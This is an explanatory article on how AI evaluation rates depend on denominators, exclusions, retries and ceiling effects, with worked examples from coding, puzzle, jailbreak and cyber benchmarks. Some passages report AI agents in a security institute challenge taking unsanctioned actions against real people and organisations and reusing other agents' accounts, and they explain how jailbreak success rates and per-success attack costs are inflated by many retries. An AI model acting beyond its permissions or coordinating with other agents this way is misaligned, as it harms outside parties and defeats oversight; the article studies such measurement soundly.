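# Denominators and ceiling effects in reported AI evaluation results

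## What a reported rate is made of

An AI evaluation tests an AI system on a set of problems, and a grader (a program, a person or another AI model) judges each response. The public usually sees the overall result as a percentage, such as the share of programming tasks a model solved, of attacks that got past its safeguards, or of its answers that were wrong. Laboratories, governments and journalists use these figures to rank models, follow progress and help decide whether a model is safe to release. Each figure is a fraction, so it depends on the denominator as well as the numerator. It also can't go below 0% or above 100%, and scores close to either limit are hard to interpret.

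### One log, six percentages

In an invented example, a company wants to know how well its model repairs faulty spreadsheets. The evaluators write 40 repair tasks and run the model 5 times on each, for a total of 200 attempts, where an attempt is one run of a model on one task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls an attempt a "trial" and gives the usual reason for running several: a model's output varies, so it might pass a task on one run and fail it on another.

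Of the 200 attempts in the log, the model repaired the spreadsheet in 102, produced a repair that did not work in 68, and refused to start in 20. The refusals were all five attempts at each of four tasks involving payroll data. The other 10 attempts crashed because the test computer ran out of memory. The model solved 12 tasks on every attempt, 18 on some attempts, and 10 on none, including the four payroll tasks.

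How good is the model at repairing spreadsheets?

| What the evaluators count | Fraction | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Solved attempts, out of all attempts | 102 / 200 | 51% |
| Solved attempts, out of attempts that did not crash | 102 / 190 | 54% |
| Solved attempts, out of attempts that produced a repair | 102 / 170 | 60% |
| Tasks solved at least once, out of all tasks | 30 / 40 | 75% |
| Tasks solved at least once, out of tasks the model did not refuse | 30 / 36 | 83% |
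| Tasks solved all five times, out of all tasks | 12 / 40 | 30% |

Every row is correct and could be useful to somebody. The 51% counts crashes caused by the test computer's lack of memory as failures, which seems unfair to the model, though a customer whose own computer is just as short of memory may not care whose fault the crashes are. The 54% excludes the crashes but still counts a refusal as a failure, as would a payroll clerk with a broken spreadsheet. The 60% measures the quality of the repairs, counting only cases where the model produced one. The 75% is relevant to someone who can run the tool five times and recognise a good result, and the 30% to someone who wants to run it every night unsupervised.

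If the marketing department prints 83% and the engineers warn that the figure is 30%, neither has made an arithmetical mistake.

The numerator of a reported rate is the number of cases in which the outcome occurred, and the denominator is the number of cases it is divided by. The unit of counting is the kind of case counted, which is attempts in the first three rows of the table and tasks in the other three. Other evaluations count single actions, conversations or users. An exclusion is a case that the evaluators ran or planned but left out of the denominator. The first three rows have the same numerator and differ only in their exclusions. Switching from attempts to tasks changes both numbers, and evaluators must also decide when to count a task as solved if the model solves it only some of the time.

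The outcome in the numerator also needs a clear definition. Subtracting the model's 51% solve rate from 100 overstates how often it got a repair wrong, because the other 49% of attempts include refusals and crashes. The model produced 68 bad repairs, which is 34% of all attempts, or 40% of the attempts that ended in a repair. Refusals and crashes make up the remaining 15% of attempts, and a "failure rate" could sensibly include or exclude them.

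### Why the bare percentage is not enough

If the company publishes only "60%", nobody outside it can recompute the figure. If it publishes "102 of 170 attempts that produced a repair, out of 200 run", a reader can redo the division, notice that the rate leaves out 30 attempts, and ask what happened to them.

Two companies' rates can't be reliably compared unless both treat refusals and crashes the same way. Suppose a rival firm announces that its model repairs 51% of spreadsheets, against the company's 60%. As shown above, the company's own log yields either figure, 60% if refusals and crashes are left out and 51% if they are counted. The gap of nine percentage points could therefore come entirely from how each firm counted.

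People who explain medical risks to patients have long known about this problem. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids, objects to the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it leaves out the denominator. The guide favors a wording that includes the group and the time period: every year, 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes. "The attack succeeds 10% of the time" has the same defect. It could mean that 10% of single attempts succeed, or that 10% of the harmful requests on a list succeed at least once when each is tried fifty times. A model with the second rate is much harder to attack than a model with the first.

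Converting a count to a percentage discards information, most obviously the number of cases. Sixty percent may be 102 of 170 or 3 of 5. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), a study of how to choose between language models for different kinds of question, each combination of task and language has 14 questions, so scores within a combination differ by multiples of 7.14 points, and a seven-point lead is one question. The exception is one combination in which a technical failure left two of the models with 13 questions. In an evaluation with 40 tasks, a common size, each task is worth 2.5 points. Anthropic recommends that teams building their first evaluation start with 20 to 50 tasks, reasoning that early changes to a system have effects large enough to show up in a small sample. Statisticians express the uncertainty in such a small count with a confidence interval, a range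 computed by a method whose ranges contain the true rate a stated share of the time, usually 95%.

A reported rate also omits the exclusions, which are seldom random. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on a standard checklist for reporting clinical trials, asks for three numbers in each group: the patients assigned to it, those who received the treatment and those whom the researchers analysed. It explains that participants who drop out of the analysis are unlikely to resemble the rest. Similarly, in the spreadsheet log, 20 of the 30 attempts missing from the 60% figure were on the payroll tasks, so the figure contains no information about payroll.

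And the unit goes too. Nothing in the figure "75%" reveals that it counts tasks, or that each task had five chances.

### What the rate is supposed to estimate

The company wrote these 40 spreadsheets to learn about the spreadsheets its customers have. The estimand is the quantity in the world that a reported rate is meant to estimate. *Measured or Real?* (2026), a paper on measurements that researchers take with AI models, has almost the same definition, "the population quantity we want to estimate". People often report the estimate, which is the number that came out of the log, without stating the estimand.

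One set of results can serve several estimands, a point Huang (2026) makes about public rankings of AI agents in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* The plain average describes success on the mix of tasks in the benchmark, and reweighting the same results describes success on some other mix. In the spreadsheet test, suppose 30 of the tasks concern faulty formulas and 10 concern broken macros (small programs inside a spreadsheet). The model solved 90 of 150 formula attempts, or 60%, and 12 of 50 macro attempts, or 24%. Together that is the familiar 51%, which is correct for the benchmark's mix. If half of the customers' problems concern macros, the better estimate for them is halfway between 60% and 24%, which is 42%, and calculating it doesn't require rerunning the test.

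In *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of a longer publication on the statistics of AI testing, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. Evaluators commonly report one percentage without deciding which they mean. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that population. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark even when the evidence is too weak to show that they differ on similar questions in general.

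The estimand also has to specify what was tested, which is rarely the model alone. For an agent, Huang lists the underlying model, the scaffold (the prompts, tools and control logic around it), the rule for when to stop, the source of the grades and the budget of time and money. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind forecasts of AI progress, states that a benchmark result "is not an intrinsic property of a model". The same model with more memory on the test computer would have had fewer crashes and perhaps a higher score.

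For the same reason, the definition of the estimand should cover crashes and refusals. US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on clinical trials says that a description of the estimand should cover events such as a patient abandoning the treatment, taking another drug or dying. Different ways of handling these events answer different clinical questions, so researchers must specify which question they are asking. A refused attempt is comparable to a patient stopping treatment. It is defensible either to count the refusal as a failure or to leave it out, but the two choices estimate different quantities.

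In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make a clear case for settling the estimand, the quantity to be estimated, first. They study the attack success rate, which is the fraction of attacks on an AI system that a judge counts as successful. They imagine a medical study that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. The comparison would be invalid even with ten thousand more patients, because the two rates estimate different things. They argue that comparisons of attack success rates commonly have this flaw. A precisely defined rate can also fail to measure anything useful. Chouldechova and colleagues note that one could define undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", which would give an exact and repeatable rate that is useless as a measure of safety.

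### The two ends of the scale

A rate cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and scores near either limit can hide real differences. If a school exam is so easy that half the class gets full marks, the teacher learns that those pupils know at least as much as the exam required, but cannot tell the very good ones from the good ones. This is a ceiling effect, the loss of visible differences because scores are close to the highest value the test can give. A floor effect is the same loss at the bottom, as when an exam is so hard that nearly everyone gets close to zero.

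Liu and Wang (2020), in *t-Test and ANOVA for data with ceiling and/or floor effects*, describe scores at the ceiling as censored, meaning that the true value is known only in part. The true level is at or above the ceiling, but the score doesn't show how far above. They distinguish this from the case where a person has reached the limit of their ability. Both cases produce top marks, and only a harder test can tell them apart. In their survey of psychology and education papers that mention ceiling or floor effects, more than half of those using either of two standard methods for comparing group averages treated the extreme scores as true values, which suggests that researchers often overlook the problem.

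AI benchmarks can have the same problem. If one model solves 198 of the 200 spreadsheet attempts and another solves all 200, the tasks are too easy to show whether the second model is slightly better or vastly better. A benchmark is saturated when the top models all score near its ceiling and nobody can reliably tell them apart. Saturation does no harm for some purposes. Anthropic recommends keeping a set of tests on which the system should score nearly 100%, to detect when something that used to work stops working.

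In AI safety, the usual example of a floor effect looks like good news. If an attack succeeds in 0 of 200 attempts, the model may be well defended or the attack may be weak, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

A single rate, such as success on 96% of attempts, is a level. An effect is the difference in outcome between two conditions that differ in a known way. Suppose the company gives its model a formula-checking tool, and a later version with the tool succeeds on 192 of the 200 attempts, or 96%. That figure alone is no evidence that the tool helps. If the same version succeeds on 40 of 200 attempts (20%) without the tool, the tool has an effect of 76 percentage points. If it succeeds on 190 (95%) without the tool, the effect is one point, and it could not have been more than five because only ten attempts failed without the tool. The one-point effect doesn't show that the tool is useless,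 since the tasks may have been too easy for it to matter.

An effect is the difference between two rates, so both denominators matter. The full 76 points can be attributed to the tool only if both conditions used the same tasks, the same unit of counting and the same rule for crashes and refusals. If the evaluators counted crashes as failures without the tool but excluded them with it, some of the 76 points came from the counting rule.

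## Counting attempts, tasks or actions

In the invented spreadsheet log, the success rate was 51% when the evaluators counted attempts. When they counted tasks, it was 75% if one success in five runs was enough and 30% if all five had to succeed. Some evaluations run hundreds of attempts per task, and in those the choice of unit can affect the success rate more than any difference between the models.

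### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Suppose a model attempts one task 10 times and succeeds 3 times, a rate of 30% per attempt. A user who will run the model three times and keep the best result cares about pass@3, where pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

To estimate it, treat the 10 logged attempts as a pool and work out how often three attempts drawn at random would all be failures. The notation C(n, k) stands for the number of ways to pick k items out of n. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three attempts from the ten, and C(7, 3) = 35 ways to pick three from the seven failures. So 35 of the 120 possible draws (29.2%) contain no success, and the remaining 70.8% contain at least one. For c successes in n attempts, the general formula is:

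pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The opposite requirement, which some papers write as pass^k, is that all k attempts succeed. Its estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of draws containing only successes. With three successes in the pool, only one of the 120 draws qualifies, or 0.8%.

| Attempts drawn (k) | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 6.7% |
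| 3 | 70.8% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 91.7% | 0% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% |

The last row shows 100% because the log has only seven failures, so any eight attempts drawn from it must include a success. The model could still fail all of its next eight attempts. Evaluators need many more attempts than k for these estimates to be informative.

Over many repetitions of the experiment, the formulas based on draws are right on average, provided that the attempts are independent. Treating 30% as the model's exact chance of success instead gives 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7% for at least one success in three attempts, and 0.3³ = 2.7% for three successes in a row. But 30% is an estimate from ten attempts, and its errors don't cancel out when it is raised to a power. On average, this shortcut gives a result that is too low for "at least one" and too high for "all".

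Pass@k suits work in which failures matter little and a success is easy to recognise, such as code with a reliable automatic test or a proof that a computer can check. A 70.8% chance that at least one of three drafts is good is much less useful if nobody can tell the good drafts from the bad. The all-succeed rate suits unattended work. A tool that succeeds on 90% of nights has only about a 4% chance of getting through 30 nights without a failure.

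To report pass@3 or the all-three rate for a whole benchmark, evaluators should compute it for each task and then average, because the overall success rate per attempt doesn't determine it. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of two tasks and succeeds in half of the 20 attempts. If it succeeds five times on each task, pass@3 is 91.7% and the all-three rate is 8.3%. If it succeeds ten times on one task and never on the other, both rates are 50%.

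Real results can differ greatly from what a uniform success rate would predict. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for that model, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had an independent 55.9% chance of success, Sol would have solved about 96% of tasks within four attempts. The actual gain of 12.8 points suggests that Sol solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, and that more attempts would rarely help with the second group.

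### Attack success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the denominator of an "attack success rate" is the number of goals, meaning the harmful requests on a list, and not the number of attacks, despite the name. Researchers decide how many tries to allow at each goal before recording a failure, so they can raise the rate by allowing more.

In one published comparison, researchers reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an older one on the same model. For their own method, they generated 392 responses to each request (8 under each of 49 settings), used a scoring model to select the most promising one, and counted the request as a success if an automated grader accepted that response. For the older method, they generated one response per request. The 0.89 is therefore close to a pass@392, and the 0.31 is a pass@1.

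With 392 chances, a very weak method can look strong. If one response has probability p of succeeding, the probability of at least one success in K independent responses is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1% and K = 392, that is 98%. Even p = 0.1% gives 32%. The newer method may still be better, but this comparison can't show it. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the older method 392 chances as well, which was feasible because that method had already produced 500 candidate versions of each request.

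They also reran part of the experiment with the original 100 requests and 49 responses per request under every setting. The success rate per response stayed near 0.2 across nearly all the settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose under settings that made the model's outputs more varied. Those settings reduced the chance of success for many requests but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others. A request that goes from 0% to 2% barely changes the average per response, yet its chance of at least one success in 49 goes from 0% to 63%. The original study had concluded that some settings make models more vulnerable. On this evidence, more varied outputs raised the success rate only when one success among many responses was enough to count.

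The other reanalysis concerns a large study of 17 attack methods on eight models. Each method had about 50 tries per request, while the baseline, the unmodified request, had one. On one of the models, the baseline succeeded for 0.31 of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to that model 50 times each, under settings that produce varied outputs, and at least one response succeeded for 0.83 of the requests. The study reported a rate of 0.88 for its best method, and most of the others scored below 0.6 on that family of models. The two teams used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 aren't strictly comparable, but much of the best method's apparent advantage over the baseline could come from having fifty tries instead of one.

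All 160 requests in the study were meant to break AI companies' usage policies. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten about political activities and found that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two plainly broke no rule. If a model answers one of those two, the answer still counts as a successful attack in the study.

Judge errors distort the numerator, even when the judge is equally accurate on both models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of each model's responses are harmful and the judge is right 80% of the time on each model. If the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%. If it catches 90% of the second model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%.

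### What a success costs

Making 392 attempts costs money. *When Success Rates Mislead*, an analysis by Irregular, a company that tests the cyber capabilities of AI models, proposes measuring the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful runs.

In one of Irregular's challenges, about the incorrect use of a cryptographic scheme, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 each. Dividing $3.81 by 0.017 gives $224 per success. In another challenge, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a known vulnerability, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Each success cost over four times as much in the second challenge despite the higher success rate, partly because Irregular allowed up to 1,000 steps per run there and only 100 in the first.

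This calculation includes the cost of failed runs, which makes them harder to leave out by accident. Successful runs in the network challenge cost only $7.15 on average, because a run ends when the model reaches the goal and otherwise keeps adding costs until the limit. Quoting $7.15 as the cost of a success would leave out the money spent on failed runs.

The $224 is an average, so spending it does not guarantee a success. At a 1.7% success rate per run, an attacker who spends that sum on 59 independent runs still has about a 36% chance of no success. A 90% chance of at least one success would take about 135 runs and cost a little over $500.

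Cost per success is more informative than the success rate when attackers can retry freely, have many possible targets and lose little by failing. If a run costs $1 and succeeds 1% of the time, a success costs $100 on average. Cost per success also reflects price drops, which the success rate does not. If a new model succeeds as often as the old one at a hundredth of the price, an attack that used to cost $100,000 costs $1,000. The measure is less useful for a state-backed group attacking one well-defended live system, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders or close off the route for good. That group cares more about its chance of success in the first few tries than about money.

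Irregular goes further and argues that a challenge should count as practically solved when even a slim chance of success comes at a manageable cost. That seems right for an attacker with many targets, but the cost may be hard to estimate. A success rate of 4.16% is what one success in 24 runs would produce, and a cost estimate based on one success could easily be off several-fold. Prices also change, and a test network without active defenders may be cheaper to beat than a real one.

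The division is impossible when there are no successes. Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluators spent before giving up, since a task still unsolved after $10,000 of computing is very different from one abandoned after $2.

### Actions within a run

An agent can take hundreds of actions in a single run, and several of them may be harmful. In its August 2026 *Incident Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes running a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. The AI agents worked on simulated networks, with open internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, and the institute catalogued 19 such actions.

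The 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs are an average of 0.16 per run, not a share of 15.6%. This average could exceed 1 if some runs contained enough unsanctioned actions. Ten of the 122 runs, or 8.2%, contained at least one. Calculating the share of actions that were unsanctioned would require dividing by the total number of actions the agents took across all runs. That share would presumably be tiny, since the agents took many steps in each run.

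The overall 8.2% also mixes models that behaved very differently.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (20.9%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (2.9%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 (0%) | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8.2%) | 19 |

AISI attributes the two GPT-5.6 Sol actions to a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5. The row for the five other models also comes from subtraction. Mythos 5 was responsible for 89% of the unsanctioned actions, but unlike the 20.9% figure, that share depends partly on how often AISI ran each model.

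The 20.9% does not establish Mythos 5's general rate of misbehaviour. AISI stresses that the 19 actions "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. AISI also found that an agent had left public messages offering to collaborate and that later agents had reused its accounts, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI writes that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

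Each unit suits a different safety question. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone overnight needs the share of runs in which anything goes wrong. To design a filter that checks each action before it happens, a developer needs the share of actions that are bad, because that determines how many false alarms the filter will raise for each bad action it catches.

### Averaging over tasks or over categories

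A benchmark usually has several categories of task, and they are seldom the same size. Suppose a test has 100 short tasks and 10 long ones, and a model solves 90 of the short tasks and 2 of the long ones. It solved 92 of the 110 tasks, or 83.6%, but the average of its two category scores, 90% and 20%, is 55%.

Averaging by category gives each long task ten times the weight of a short one. Solving one more long task raises the category average by 5 points and the task average by 0.9. If the benchmark has 100 short tasks because users mostly bring short tasks, 83.6% better describes what they will experience. If short tasks were included in that number because they are easy to write, the 10-to-1 mix doesn't reflect use and 55% may be fairer, though ten tasks then carry half the weight.

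The ranking of two models that attempt the same tasks can depend on whether their results are averaged by task or by category. Suppose a second model solves 80 of the 100 short tasks and 8 of the 10 long ones, so it scores 80% by either method. It ranks behind the first model by task (80% against 83.6%) but far ahead by category (80% against 55%). The order changes because each model leads in one category and the two methods weight the categories differently.

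A stranger reversal can happen when the models attempt different mixes of tasks:

| | Short tasks | Long tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 / 100 (90%) | 2 / 10 (20%) | 92 / 110 (83.6%) |
| Model B | 10 / 10 (100%) | 30 / 100 (30%) | 40 / 110 (36.4%) |

Model B is better than Model A at both short and long tasks, but its overall rate is less than half of Model A's. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Model B attempted mostly long tasks, which are hard for both models, so its overall rate mainly reflects its mix of tasks. If Model B had attempted Model A's mix of 100 short tasks and 10 long ones, and solved each type at the same rate as before, it would have solved 103 tasks, or 93.6%.

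Simpson's paradox can't occur if both models attempt the same tasks and each task has the same weight for both, because a model that leads in every category then leads overall. The risk is greatest when nobody controls which model attempts which tasks. If a company's staff send their hardest problems to the model they trust most, that model may have the lowest success rate in the company's logs. The paradox can also occur in a formal benchmark when crashes or refusals remove more hard tasks from one model's denominator than from another's.

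### Credit for unfinished work

The discussion so far has treated each attempt as a success or a failure, which is a crude measure for long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, presents a benchmark of 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from disorganized emails, receipts and bank records. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Tasks have 27 checkpoints on average, and the grader checks the final state of the computer against all of a task's checkpoints.

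*RSIAgent* (2026), a study of self-improving agents that uses the benchmark, gives formulas for two scores. Each task gets a score between 0 and 1. The partial score is the average of those task scores, and the binary score is the share of tasks that score exactly 1. Both weight every task equally.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the original paper, had a binary score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8% on the same tasks. The fully completed tasks contribute 20.6 of the 54.8 points, so the tasks it didn't finish earned an average of about 43% credit. A partly completed expense claim is of little use to a customer who needs it filed. But a developer may learn a great deal from the partial score, because a binary score can't distinguish an agent that did nothing from one that forgot the last check. XLANG Lab and collaborators give this as their reason for awarding partial credit.

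Full completion is like the all-succeed rate, except that it requires every checkpoint to pass rather than every attempt. If an agent passed each of 27 checkpoints with an independent probability of 95%, it would complete only 25% of tasks. Real checkpoints aren't independent, but the arithmetic helps explain how an agent can get a respectable partial score and a poor binary one.

The two scores can also rank models differently. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 on binary score, 18.2% to 13.0%, but trailed it slightly on partial score, 48.9% to 49.5%, because GPT-5.5 got somewhat further on the tasks it didn't finish. GPT-5.5 also produced about a quarter as much text per task. That makes it look much more efficient when judged by partial score, although Claude finished about five more tasks in every hundred.

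In September 2026, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for GPT-6 Astra. The matching figure for Claude Opus 4.8 is its partial score of 54.8%, not the 20.6% from June, so the gap is 17.8 points rather than 52. Even these two partial scores come from different tests, because OpenAI used the August release of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access, which *RSIAgent* counts as 82 of the 108. The safest comparison is with the other models in OpenAI's table for that version, GPT-5.6 Sol at 65.7% and Claude Opus 5 at 70.2%. Astra's partial score doesn't show how many tasks it finished, only that the share can't be higher than 72.6%.

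### What an ARC-AGI-3 percentage measures

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark, bases the score on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so the headline percentage isn't a share of games, levels or attempts.

Scores are first calculated for each level of a game. The foundation tested ten members of the public on each game, ranked those who completed a given level by their number of actions, and took the upper-median person as the baseline (for example, the third best of five). If that person took *h* actions and the model takes *a* actions, the level score is (*h*/*a*)². A model that takes as many actions as the baseline person gets 100%, one that takes twice as many gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero.

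The foundation limits a level score to 115% so one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. The formula in its paper applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text gives 115% as the maximum. *VISTA* (2026), a study of visual reasoning that used the official scoring program, applies the limit after squaring, which agrees with the text.

The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, with later levels counting for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths. The game score can't exceed the combined weight of the levels the model completed, so a model that finishes only the first three levels can get at most 6/15, or 40%, however efficient it was. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

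A model might complete the first three levels of such a game, matching the human baseline on the first and taking twice as many actions on the second and third. Its level scores would be 100%, 25% and 25%, and its game score would be (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 15%. It would have completed 60% of the levels and 0% of the games. If it had finished all five levels with twice the human action count on each, its game score would be 25%, and it would have completed 100% of the games.

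So a low score may come from a model that can't solve the games or from one that solves them inefficiently. The foundation squared the ratio because it wants to measure efficient learning and penalise blind trial and error. It also stops a model that uses five times as many actions as a human on a level, at which point finishing would score only about 4%.

This affects the comparison most often quoted from the paper, that humans can solve 100% of the games while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The human figure is a share of games, which the foundation guaranteed would be 100% by considering only games that at least two of the ten testers had completed, while the AI figure is an efficiency score. A typical tester who got stuck halfway through a game or took unnecessary actions would also score well under 100% by the formula applied to the models.

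GPT-6 Astra's results include figures in different units. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an efficiency score of 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games) and 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's earlier reasoning. In the second harness, Astra at its highest reasoning setting also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, an ordinary share with levels as the denominator. It used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average, but this barely affects the headline score, because a model reaches the 115% limit on a level once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline.

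## Cases left out: broken tasks, refusals, invalid answers and cheating

Most evaluation logs contain some cases that are neither a plain success nor a plain failure. Sometimes the test computer crashes, or the model refuses the task, replies in a form the grader can't read, or gets the right answer by breaking the rules. Evaluators can count such a case as a failure or a success, or drop it from both the numerator and the denominator.

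Dropping the case may look neutral, but it is a guess too. Suppose there are N cases, of which S succeeded and M are missing, meaning that the evaluators have no usable result for them. Dropping the missing cases gives a rate of S/(N − M). This equals the rate over all N cases only if the missing ones would have succeeded exactly as often as the rest. Otherwise the error is:

error = (M/N) × (success rate of the cases kept − success rate the missing cases would have had)

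The last term is unknown, but it must lie between 0% and 100%. If every missing case would have failed, the rate over all N cases is S/N. If every one would have succeeded, it is (S + M)/N. The true rate lies between these bounds regardless of why the cases are missing, and the gap between them is M/N.

In the invented spreadsheet log, the model solved 102 of 200 attempts and 10 attempts crashed. If none had crashed, the model would have solved between 51% (102 of 200) and 56% (112 of 200). If the 20 refusals count as missing too, the upper bound rises to 66% (132 of 200). This wider range is needed only to estimate how often the model would have succeeded if it had tried every task. If refusals count as failures, their results are already known and the range stays at 51% to 56%.

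### GPT-5 and the 23 missing problems

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, writes a fix, and passes if the project's tests accept it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives GPT-5 a score of 74.9%, with a note under the chart that OpenAI's scores omit 23 of the 500 problems. The denominator is therefore 477, and GPT-5 solved about 357 of them. (No whole number out of 477 gives exactly 74.9%, so the score is probably an average over several runs.)

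Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the obvious rival that month, scored 74.5%, up from 72.5% for its predecessor (InfoQ, 2025). Anthropic notes in *Claude Opus 4.1* that its scores cover all 500 problems, while OpenAI's cover a 477-problem subset.

| Treatment of the 23 omitted problems | GPT-5's approximate count | GPT-5's rate | Against Opus 4.1's 74.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All count as failures | 357 / 500 | 71.4% | 3.1 points behind |
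| Left out | 357 / 477 | 74.9% | 0.4 points ahead |
| All count as successes | 380 / 500 | 76.0% | 1.5 points ahead |

GPT-5 would have needed to solve about 16 of the 23 omitted problems, or 70%, to finish ahead on the full set. That is a little below its rate on the other problems. GPT-5 was probably just ahead if the omitted problems were as easy as the rest, but it was behind if they were somewhat harder.

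Scoring both models on the same 477 problems would be fairer, and OpenAI made this possible by listing the 23 omitted problems by name. But it requires Claude's result on each problem, not just its overall 74.5%. Claude solved about 372 of the 500. Its score on the remaining 477 would be about 73% if it solved all 23 of the omitted problems and about 78% if it solved none of them, a range that includes GPT-5's 74.9%.

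Under the chart, OpenAI says it left out problems "whose solutions did not reliably pass on our infrastructure", presumably meaning the known correct solutions, but in a footnote it says that the problems "could not run". The difference matters slightly, because a problem that can't run gives no result, while one whose correct solution passes only sometimes gives an unreliable result. The original SWE-bench, from which OpenAI and its reviewers selected the 500 problems, could give unreliable results because some tests could fail spuriously depending on the operating system or Python version, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

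On either wording, the fault was in the test set-up, not in what GPT-5 wrote, which is a reasonable ground for leaving a problem out. OpenAI left the same problems out for its older model o3, so o3's 69.1% and GPT-5's 74.9% have the same denominator. GPT-5's score is not comparable, however, with a competitor's score on all 500 problems.

Omitting some problems was fairly common among AI developers, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how that research organisation runs the benchmark. Anthropic used 489 of the 500 problems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fixed the rest and moved to the full set. Epoch drops 16, typically because their tests need network access or a project version conflicts with the software it depends on.

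Epoch's 16 omissions out of 500 problems could shift a score by 3.2 points if a model solved everything else and none of the 16. To see how much they matter in practice, Epoch looked up the omitted problems in another group's published runs and found that 11 of them had each been solved by at least one model. It also recalculated GPT-5 Mini's score in those runs without the omitted problems and got 59.8% instead of 59.9%, so the omission hardly matters for that model. Assuming the same of OpenAI's 23 omissions would require a similar check, which takes little work.

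### Refusals and unreadable replies

A problem that won't run on the evaluators' computers is left out for every model they test. Refusals and unreadable replies depend on the model, so leaving them out can give each model a different denominator.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 judge models, which grade other models' work, give the same verdict when the instruction is reworded. In one task, the judge reads two passages and picks the one more relevant to a medical query. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received 1,000 of these requests and returned 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed replies that a program could not read as "A" or "B".

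A program that counts everything other than a verdict as a format failure gives Sonnet a failure rate of 41.7% (417 of 1,000). Bellibatlu and colleagues first remove the refusals, because in those cases the provider stopped the reply before the model gave any judgement, and get 22.4% (168 of 751). The lower figure better measures how often Sonnet failed to follow the required format. A developer who saw only the 41.7% might spend a week rewording the instruction about "A" and "B", when six in ten of the failures were refusals on medical topics. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% of the same prompts and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

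Bellibatlu and colleagues' main score is the share of pairs in which the judge gave the same verdict under both wordings. They drop a pair if either reply was a refusal, but count it as a disagreement if either reply was malformed. They rejected treating refusal as a third kind of answer because a judge that refused everything would then get a perfect score.

They acknowledge that rewording a request can change whether the model refuses it, so dropping the refused pairs removes some of the cases that the rewording affected. They therefore also give bounds. For Sonnet on the medical task, the agreement rate could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746, a gap of 0.26 that comes from 130 unresolved pairs out of 500. They also compared Sonnet, Opus and Haiku on only the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered under both wordings, and no judge's estimate moved by more than 0.008. Uneven refusals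 therefore don't explain the differences between the three judges on this task, although Sonnet's own agreement rate remains very uncertain.

Counting malformed replies as disagreements can also mislead. Sonnet's replies were malformed 32.7% of the time in one set of wordings and 12.2% in the other, so much of the apparent change in its answers was a change in formatting. Bellibatlu and colleagues leave this result out of their claims about which tasks are least stable.

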